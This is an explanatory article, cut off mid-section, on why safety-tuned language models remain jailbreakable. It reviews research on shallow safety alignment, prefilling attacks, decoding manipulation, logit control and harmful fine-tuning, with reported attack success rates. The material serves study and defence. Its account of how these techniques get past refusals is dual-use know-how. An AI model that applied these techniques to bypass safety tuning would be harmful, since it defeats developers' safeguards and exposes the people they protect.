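# Why safety-tuned language models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, and whether this follows from training objectives

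## How a chat model produces text and what safety tuning changes

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers first pretrain a base model on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions instead of merely continuing documents. This later training includes safety tuning, which makes the model refuse harmful requests, though the refusals often fail. A jailbreak is any input or intervention that makes a safety-tuned model give an answer its developers tuned it to refuse. Some jailbreaks reword the request, while others change only how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. Researchers disagree about whether this weakness follows from what developers train the models to do or only from how well they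 have done it so far, and the disagreement depends on some details of how a model produces text.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Language models work with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Before a conversation reaches the model, software converts it into one sequence of tokens, with special markers between the speakers. Lambert's textbook on tuning methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), shows that this sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The calculation does not distinguish tokens the model produced from tokens somebody else placed in the assistant's turn. This makes prefilling possible, where a person supplies the first tokens of the answer and the model must continue from them.

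For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid c) = \frac{\exp(u_v / t)}{\sum_{w \in V} \exp(u_w / t)}$$

Here $c$ is the context (all the tokens so far), $V$ is the vocabulary, $u_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over every token $w$ in $V$, and $t$ is the temperature, a positive number that the operator chooses. If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 5, 2 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. At temperature 2 they are closer together, at about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06, and at temperature 0.5 the first token's probability rises to about 0.997. The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so at any positive temperature softmax gives every token some probability, however absurd it would be in context.

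The probability of a whole answer follows from the product rule:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $n$ tokens, $y_i$ is its $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before that one. Any particular long answer is very improbable: a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.00003. For safety the interesting quantity is therefore the combined probability of all the harmful answers to a request.

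A response's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so one low probability near the start limits the probability of the whole response. If the tokens that could open a compliant answer have a combined probability of 0.001, then all compliant answers together have a probability of at most 0.001, even if every later conditional probability is the same as in the base model. Researchers use the term "shallow safety alignment" when tuning works mainly in this way, by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens.

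### Decoding

Decoding is the procedure that picks tokens, one after another, from these probabilities. The simplest method, pure sampling, draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Another, beam search, keeps several of the most probable partial texts and extends them. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared such methods on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, and found that beam search produced repetitive loops while pure sampling produced incoherent text. They attributed the incoherence to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold a meaningful share of the probability. If the tail holds one per cent of the probability at every step, a passage of 200 tokens has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one token from it.

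The usual remedy is to cut the tail off. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so the set grows and shrinks with the context. Both methods then rescale what is left:

$$p'(v \mid c) = \begin{cases} p(v \mid c)/S & \text{if } v \in K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

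where $K$ is the set of kept tokens and $S$ is their total probability before rescaling. In the three-token example at temperature 1, top-k with $k = 2$ removes the last token, and top-p with $p = 0.9$ leaves only the first, which is then certain.

*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) attributes the tail of unlikely tokens to softmax, which must give even unrealistic continuations a nonzero probability. Truncation then sets many of these probabilities to zero during decoding, but anyone with the necessary access can switch it off, and a token removed in one context may be kept after a different opening. Truncation also ignores meaning, so it removes a rare harmful continuation but can also remove a rare refusal when compliance is already likely.

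### Pretraining

The logits come from training. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $D$ the training texts, $x$ a text of $T$ tokens drawn from $D$, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over such draws. A token adds 0.69 to the loss (with natural logarithms) if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. This amount grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so pretraining pushes the model to give some probability to everything that occurs in its data. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the data inevitably includes harmful material.

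A base model has no particular tendency to help or to refuse. In an example from Lambert, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, was given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the right name, then continued with scraps of web text about legislation and calendars. A tuned model answered in two sentences and stopped. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI started from this difference in behaviour when they developed InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), they called the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following instructions "helpfully and safely".

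### Safety tuning

The simplest form of tuning is supervised fine-tuning, or learning by imitation. People (or, nowadays, other models) write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train on these:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

$D_{\text{SFT}}$ is the collection of prompts $x$ with model answers $y$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, the same kind of object as $p_\theta$ above. This is the same next-token loss, but it counts only the tokens of the answer. For safety, the collection includes harmful requests paired with refusals. Yi and colleagues cite experiments in which too much safety data made a model over-sensitive to harmless prompts.

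Imitation shows a model what to write and gives it no examples of what to avoid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds these. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. They then adjusted the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

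$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is a set of prompts, $y$ is an answer that the model itself generates, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for the whole answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (usually the result of supervised fine-tuning), and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, and because the model may otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

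$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

In an example with only two tokens, one opens a refusal and the other opens a compliant answer. The reference $Q$ gives each a probability of 0.5, and the tuned model $P$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two distributions agreed. The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions, and is about 0.51 when measured from $Q$ to $P$.

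The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work. The optimal model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the only answers are a refusal and a compliant one, equally likely under the reference, and the refusal earns one more unit of reward. At the optimum, compliance has a probability of 0.12 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 0.00005 when $\beta = 0.1$. As long as rewards are finite and $\beta$ is above zero, compliance keeps a nonzero probability if it had one under the reference. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

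Direct preference optimisation aims at the same solution without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. It works directly on pairs of answers:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In each record of the preference data $D_{\text{pref}}$, $y_w$ is the answer that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The term $h_\theta(x, y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under $\pi_\theta$ and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so it measures how much training has changed that probability. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and the two models are as before. For a harmful request, $y_w$ would be a refusal and $y_l$ a compliant answer. The loss falls as $h_\theta(x,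 y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l)$ grows. Because the loss depends only on this difference, it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice, with the rejected answer's probability falling faster. The lost probability must shift to other answers, and some researchers suspect that it goes to ones the data never covered.

These formulas describe the published core of safety tuning. Below, "the safety objective" means an objective of this kind, which favors responses with high reward or preference and penalizes moving away from a reference model. Commercial practice is more elaborate. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for imitation, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used around a million examples for imitation and another million preference pairs. According to Lambert,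 the leading models of 2026 go through many further rounds whose details their makers have not released. Developers also decide what the objective rewards. For potentially harmful requests, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers prioritize helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

### Measuring jailbreaks

The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get an answer judged harmful when the attack is used. If 40 of 100 requests get such an answer, the rate is 40 per cent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare rates that are not comparable, as if a medical trial compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. The rate depends on the requests in the test set, on the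 temperature and other decoding settings, and on the judge, which may be a person, a search for certain phrases or another language model. Automatic judges also make errors.

The number of tries matters as much. Suppose each of a hundred requests has a 1 per cent chance of success on each try. The expected success rate is 1 per cent with one try per request, but about 63 per cent with a hundred tries per request if any success counts. If instead one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the rate is 1 per cent either way. In a real experiment with 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average one-try success rate stayed mostly flat as temperature rose, except at the highest temperatures, while the chances of success for individual requests spread out greatly.

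The meaning of an attack success rate also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Some attackers can only send text to a model and read its replies. Others can prefill the answer, change the decoding, read the logits or retrain the parameters. A high rate for an attacker who has the parameters is evidence about what the tuning did to the model, but only weak evidence about how well a public chat service would resist attacks.

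### Three meanings of "inherent"

People often call the weakness inherent, or use a similar word. *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* (O'Regan, 2025), a Princeton University article on shallow safety alignment, calls it a "universal weakness" of chatbots but also reports that researchers could reduce it with carefully built training data. These statements are compatible because "universal" here means widespread. Much of the dispute over jailbreaks involves similar ambiguity, so it helps to distinguish three claims.

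The probability claim is that any model that assigns probabilities to text is vulnerable to jailbreaks, however it was trained. It starts from the fact that softmax leaves every harmful answer with some probability. If the claim is right, the only remedies are outside the model, such as changes to decoding or filters that check the output.

According to the objective claim, the usual safety objective causes the vulnerability, and even a model that optimised it perfectly with unlimited data would be easy to jailbreak. The penalty for diverging from the reference model is an obvious possible cause. If the claim is right, developers could keep the same kind of model and train it on a different objective.

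The data-and-effort claim is that the weakness comes from what developers have done so far, and that more varied examples or longer training would remove it without changing the objective. This is easier to believe because tuning has been light. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining, and most of it went into reasoning, not refusals. Tuning's share of computation has grown since then.

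Softmax alone shows only that the probability of a harmful answer is above zero. This holds for every model that uses softmax, including those with a better objective or better data, but it does not show that every such model has an easy and reliable jailbreak. The probability could be one in a thousand or one in $10^{30}$, and only the former is worrying. How small it gets, and how far an attacker can raise it, depends on the objective and the data.

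Similarly, evidence against the objective does not show that probability models in general are flawed, because another objective might do better, or that data is useless, because well-chosen examples can compensate for a poor objective. Some explanations involve both the objective and the data. *Jailbroken* (2023) attributes jailbreaks partly to a conflict between the goals of capability and safety, which is a problem with the objective, and partly to abilities from pretraining that safety tuning failed to reach, which looks more like a problem with the data.

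Retraining experiments are the natural test of the data-and-effort claim, but their results are hard to interpret. If new data lower the attack success rate, that part of the weakness was evidently avoidable, though the training objective may still make the rest unavoidable. If the rate doesn't fall, the developers may have used too little new data. Prateek Mittal, one of the leaders of the Princeton work, told O'Regan that extending safety training beyond the first few tokens is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient on its own, a view compatible with all three claims.

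## Token-by-token comparisons of tuned and untuned models

If safety tuning mainly changes how an answer begins, comparing a chat model with its base model token by token should show it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison, and is the Princeton work that O'Regan's article describes. The paper defines shallow safety alignment as tuning that changes the base model's probabilities primarily over "the very first few output tokens", enough to produce a basic refusal.

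An extreme case illustrates the definition. Suppose tuning pushes the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The model never gives this answer when someone simply asks, so it passes ordinary safety tests. But if anything puts the first token in place, the model is certain to produce the rest. Softmax rules out an exact zero, and real models lie between this case and its opposite, so the depth of the tuning is a matter of degree.

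### Refusals that need only an opening

A chat model usually begins its refusals with the same few words. Qi and colleagues gave two chat models the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark that covers 11 kinds of harm. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

The researchers then tested whether such an opening could make an untuned model look safe. They placed it at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

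| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers (%) | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The tuned versions of these models scored 0 and 2.1 per cent with no opening supplied, so giving the base models a few opening words closes most of the gap. Qi and colleagues think the base models learned in pretraining that a text which starts with a refusal does not usually go on to comply. A tuning procedure could therefore get most of its measured safety by making a few stock opening phrases more likely. The experiment does not show that developers' tuning works this way. The grading also favours the base models, because an answer that drifted into irrelevant text would count as harmless.

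Language models also tend to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 256 harmful requests with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured how much probability two Llama base models gave to each actual next token. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Some of this rise would occur in any text, since more context makes the next token easier to predict. Still, it helps explain why the opening matters so much, because the base model can readily continue either a refusal or a harmful answer.

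### How far the models differ at each position

To find out whether real tuning takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI request. They ran the same text through a tuned model and its base model and computed, at every position $k$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

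where $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to that point. At $k=1$ the models have seen only the request. At $k=20$ they have also processed 19 tokens of compliance, and the divergence measures how differently they would go on. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the tuned model's predictions are close to those of the base model, which is consistent with the success of prefilling.

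Qi and colleagues describe this as tuning that spends most of its KL "budget" on the opening. The metaphor can mislead, because the penalty in the safety objective averages over answers that the tuned model itself writes:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)\Big]$$

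A well-tuned model almost never writes the harmful answers used in this test, so changing its predictions late in those answers would have added almost nothing directly to the penalty. The penalty alone is therefore a poor explanation for the low divergence at later positions. It seems more likely that training did little to push the predictions there to change.

KL divergence also doesn't indicate whether tuning moved a model towards refusal or compliance. In the earlier two-token example, it would have been just as large if the tuned model had favoured compliance instead of refusal. Qi and colleagues make the same point about a model they trained to recover from harmful openings. Its divergence grew at later positions, but they had to test its answers separately to learn whether it was safer.

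### Tokens the base model still favours

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar profile in newer models. With Llama 3.1 8B on HEx-PHI, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 by around the twentieth token.

Because KL divergence sums over the whole vocabulary, it hides which tokens account for a difference. Bach and colleagues therefore looked at "base-favored tokens", which the base model considers more likely than the tuned model does:

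$$B_t(x, y_{<t}) = \{\, v \in V : \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\}$$

For harmful requests where the answer had been given a compliant opening, they counted about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards. For ordinary requests, the counts were 30 and 25. The end-of-text marker was the most frequent, and the next most frequent were brackets, line breaks, quotation marks and similar tokens. Few were obviously connected with harm.

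The paper treats base-favoured tokens as signs of incomplete learning, but the definition alone does not support this. Probabilities sum to one, so any model that differs from its base must give some tokens a lower probability than the base does. A harmful token would count as base-favoured even if tuning had successfully reduced its probability from 0.4 to 0.0001. The counts are also highest at the opening, where tuning changed the model most. It would be more accurate to call these tokens ones that tuning made less likely, though even that is approximate, because the paper compares a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model and some of the differences may come from the change of release.

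During decoding, Bach and colleagues penalized tokens that the base model favoured more than the tuned model did, in proportion to the gap between the two models' logits. With this penalty, harmful answers after a prefilled opening almost disappeared. Because the penalty amplifies the changes tuning had already made, the small differences at later positions seem to favour safer answers, though they are too weak to redirect an answer on their own.

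### Fine-tuning changes the opening first

Someone with access to a chat model's parameters or a provider's fine-tuning service can very quickly train the model to stop refusing. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers. At each token position, they tracked the loss, the size of the gradient (how much training on that token changes the model's parameters) and the divergence from the original chat model.

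The loss, the gradient and the change in token probabilities were all largest at the start of the answer, because the chat model gives compliant openings very low probabilities. Low probabilities mean high losses, which produced large gradients and therefore large changes in probability. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two parameter updates, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

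This pattern alone does not prove that the changes at the start caused the collapse, but a second experiment gives stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues repeated the training with a loss that strongly resisted changes to the first five tokens and only weakly resisted changes to later ones. Llama's rate of harmful answers ended at 4.6 per cent instead of 88.9, and Gemma's at 1.9 instead of 81.6. Protecting the opening was enough to preserve most refusals, even though training could still shift the later tokens towards the harmful examples fairly freely. The experiment measured responses to plain requests, not to prefilling.

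Harmless training data can also weaken refusals. Full fine-tuning on a dataset of database queries raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 14.9 per cent, and a dataset of conversation summaries raised it to 25.5 per cent. Each run took more than 600 updates, but the rates had already reached 13.6 and 22.1 per cent after the first ten. The early tokens again had the largest gradients. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that the chat model had learned to start helpful answers with a cheerful preamble, while the new examples went straight to the point. Correcting this habit may have disturbed the refusal openings at the same positions. The measurements do not rule out other causes.

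### How much of the preference is visible early

So much of the change may occur in the opening partly because the training data allow it. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of both answers in each preference pair and trained reward models on what was left. They then measured how often these models gave the better of two complete answers the higher score, using a test that included a safety section.

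| Preference data | Full answers (%) | First half (%) | First 40% (%) | First third (%) | First quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 81.6 | 80.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 73.8 | 67.6 |
| RLHFlow | 67.3 | 66.2 | 64.4 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| SHP (written by people) | 79.1 | 80.5 | 78.3 | 77.0 | 75.9 |

The first half of each answer was nearly as useful as the whole, and sometimes more useful. Language models wrote the answers in every dataset except SHP, so the effect there could have come from a model's tendency to stay consistent with its own opening. But the effect also appears in SHP, where people wrote the answers. A training objective that only has to separate good answers from bad ones can therefore draw much of its signal from the earlier part of each answer.

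This is still some way from shallow safety alignment as defined above, because a quarter of a long answer can be a hundred tokens rather than five. Direct preference optimisation also stopped helping when answers were cut to a quarter of their length. On a general test of answer quality, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 21.5 per cent of comparisons before this training, 24.9 per cent after training on full answers, 25.2 per cent after training on half-length answers and 21.1 per cent after training on quarter-length answers. These length-adjusted win rates measure general quality, not refusals.

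### Safety from the last layer alone

Another way to study how deep tuning goes is to look at the model's layers instead of its output positions. A language model first turns the context $c$ into a list of numbers, the hidden state $f(c)$, and a final matrix $W$ then converts this into logits, $u = W f(c)$. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze everything in a Llama-2 base model except this last step. They trained a correction $\Delta W$ so that the logits $(W + \Delta W) f(c)$ gave probabilities as close as possible to those of the chat model. They call the knowledge this correction can capture "superficial" because the correction cannot change how the model processes the context.

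The uncorrected 7B base model gave unsafe answers to 66 per cent of a set of harmful requests, while the corrected base model and the chat model gave none. On school mathematics, accuracy was 3.7 per cent for the base model, 14.0 per cent for the corrected model and 23.0 per cent for the chat model, so the corrected model was evidently not refusing everything. This suggests that the base model's hidden states already contained enough information to distinguish the harmful requests from the mathematics problems, and that tuning only had to connect this information to a refusal.

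Consistent with the earlier results, Chen and colleagues found that the base and chat models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, and that the correction almost eliminated this divergence. Later differences were smaller but harder to reproduce. However, the safety test used plain requests, so the corrected model's perfect score does not show that it would resist jailbreaks as well as the chat model.

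### Other kinds of tuning and newer models

Training a model for mathematics can also change the start of its answers most. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, to compare base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. In one tuned model more than 83 per cent of positions had hardly changed, and in another more than 98 per cent. On average the changes were largest near the start of the answer, with a smaller rise at the end. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions, but it also changed the start most. An early peak is therefore weak evidence of a fault specific to safety training, since an answer's general direction is least settled at the start, whatever the subject.

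*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with and without a safety instruction. Across 500 harmful requests, the divergence between the two versions peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. This shows where an instruction changes the model's behaviour, but tuning might change it elsewhere.

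*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear exception to the early peak. Ma and colleagues trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, and only then a reply. Compared with the same model given the same instructions but no such training, the divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. These models compute probabilities in the same way as any other language model, so a peak at the first tokens cannot be an unavoidable feature of models that assign probabilities to text. The decision was still a critical point, however, because overwriting it could make the reply either safer or less safe.

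These position profiles don't show why training produced them. The same early peak could result from the training objective, the training examples or the structure of answers. The range of models is also narrow, since most of the safety measurements come from open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, released between 2023 and 2025. There appears to be no published per-token comparison of a model released in 2026 with its own base. Such a comparison requires the full probabilities from both versions, which developers of leading commercial models do not publish.

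## Experiments that intervene in decoding

Position-by-position comparisons show where tuning changed a model's probabilities, but not what the model would write after a different opening. Researchers can test this without changing the parameters by making the decoding software pick a less probable token or continue from text that someone else wrote. Whatever the model then adds still comes from the tuned parameters. Most papers present these experiments as attacks, but they also test what safety tuning left in place.

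A high success rate reveals more about the model when the experimenter supplies less of the answer. Changing the sampling settings supplies no content, adding a few words at the start supplies very little, and adding several hundred tokens supplies a good part of the answer. At the extreme, someone who can set every logit at every step could make any model, tuned or not, print any text.

### Changing how tokens are drawn

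People who run a model themselves can usually choose the temperature and the truncation rule. Yi and colleagues describe an experiment in which changing only the decoding settings produced harmful answers from 11 open models. Qi and colleagues measured the effect on an unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gives almost no harmful answers to plain requests under standard settings. When they varied the settings, the attack success rate was 54.9 per cent on HEx-PHI and 84.3 per cent on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful instructions.

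Raising the temperature makes a less likely token more probable without changing the order of the two tokens. Suppose an answer can open only with a refusal, at a probability of 0.99, or with compliance, at 0.01. Doubling the temperature halves the difference between their logits, which takes the square root of the odds and reduces them from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The decoder then selects compliance about one time in eleven. If tuning has changed little beyond the opening, the rest of the harmful answer can follow at close to the base model's probabilities.

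The two rates come from many samples under different settings, so they do not estimate what a single answer would contain. Repeated sampling finds some harmful answers even when the settings stay the same. *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, a defence paper from July 2026, still treats high-temperature sampling as a current problem, but there seem to be no published success rates of this kind for models released in 2026.

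### Supplying the start of the answer

Prefilling fixes only the opening of an answer, and the model generates the rest. Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first tokens of existing harmful answers. The attack's success rate was 42.1 per cent with 5 prefilled tokens, 51.5 with 10, 56.1 with 20 and 57.0 with 40. Most of the effect came from the first five tokens, and the next 35 added only about 15 points.

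The last figure is close to the untuned model's 68.6 per cent for plain requests, so a short opening removes most of the measured difference between the tuned and untuned models. The comparison is rough because the untuned model might also comply more often with such an opening. The other 43 per cent of the tuned model's answers with 40 supplied tokens include both refusals and answers too weak for the top harm grade, and the published rate does not separate them.

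Newer open models are no more resistant. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tested three of them on three sets of harmful requests. Each model generated one answer per request, always using the most probable next token. A classifier judged only the text the model had added. The ranges below cover the three sets.

| Model | Plain request, harmful answers (%) | Short opening (%) | 500 supplied tokens (%) |
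|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9–10.1 | 54.1–65.2 | 88.0–90.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0–5.0 | 80.5–89.0 | 90.6–94.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0–1.3 | 64.2–79.0 | 83.0–91.7 |

Bach and colleagues found a similar pattern, with success rates of 85.9 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B, 90.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 96.1 for Qwen-3-8B. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the oldest model in their test, had the lowest rate at 23.0 per cent. That is well below the rate Qi and colleagues measured for the same model, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

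In the largest survey of this weakness, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open models from six developers. They tried 115 openings on each of 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted a request as answered if at least one opening produced a response that two automatic judges both rated harmful. By this measure, which is generous to the attacker, the share of requests answered approached 100 per cent for nearly all the large recent models and was 75 per cent for the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones of the same family.

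That many attempts would raise the success rate even without supplied openings, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without one. DeepSeek-R1 answered 83 per cent of the requests at least once, so its safety tuning was already weak. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused far more consistently in this control, but the most effective type of opening, with five variants per request, succeeded on over 90 per cent of requests.

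The wording of the opening also mattered a great deal, and some types of opening worked on one model but hardly at all on another. The models evidently still respond to the opening's content, which complicates the simplest account of shallow safety alignment. If refusal depended only on the first few positions, any text filling them should have had much the same effect.

Prefilling also affects commercial models where the interface allows it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report in *Any-Depth Alignment* that 25 prefilled tokens cut the refusal rate of several open models from about 100 per cent to below 10 per cent, and that 100 tokens cut the rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to below 25 per cent. They measured refusals by looking for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so some answers counted as non-refusals may have been harmless.

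Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer. When Struppek and colleagues supplied the start of that reasoning, several models wrote harmful material there but refused once they began the final answer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was fairly resistant at the reasoning stage, with an attack success rate of 25 per cent even when any success counted. When it answered without reasoning first, the rate was at least 99 per cent. Much of this model's protection therefore seems to depend on the reasoning stage, which a person running the model can bypass.

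### Controlling the logits

An attacker who changes the logits can override the model's preferred token at every position, and so can suppress refusals that would appear late in an answer. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) orders attacks by the internal access they require. Attacks on the logits need less access than those that use gradients or retrain the model, but they may be less effective when an interface hides the token probabilities.

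The clearest measurements come from *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025), a defence paper that tested a logit-level attack on three open models using AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on between 89 and 95 per cent of requests. One of the models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, had given no harmful answers when asked plainly. The researchers also trained a version of this model, using Qi and colleagues' method, to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. The attack still succeeded on 59.4 per cent of requests to that version, because an attacker who controls the logits can suppress a late refusal as well as an early one.

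These results are good evidence that tuning left harmful knowledge in the model, since the attack did not write the substance of the answers, but they are poor evidence about how deep the tuning goes. Constant interference could defeat deep tuning too. Yi and colleagues warn that forcing improbable tokens can damage fluency and relevance, and the sample answers that Rachidy and colleagues print contain many misspellings and broken words. Judging only whether an answer is harmful may therefore overstate its practical use.

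Related attacks use a second model's probabilities to shift those of the target model. Yi and colleagues describe a case in which two small models, one safe and one unsafe, steered a larger model towards harmful answers. If such answers contain details that the small models could not have produced, those details must have survived the larger model's safety tuning. Otherwise, the small models may have supplied much of the content, and the result is weaker evidence about the larger model.

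*Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed a similar effect through interfaces that return only sampled text but let the user supply the start of the answer.

### Interventions that favour refusal

Decoding can also push a model back towards refusal. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding*, began with the observation that jailbreak prompts often leave a model torn between openings that agree and openings that refuse. Top-p sampling then keeps unusually many tokens, and the method treats a high count as a warning sign. At each step it computes the logits twice, once from the whole context and once from the answer so far without the user's request, and mixes them:

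$$u_{\text{mixed}} = (1-c)\,u_{\text{full}} + c\,u_{\text{answer}}$$

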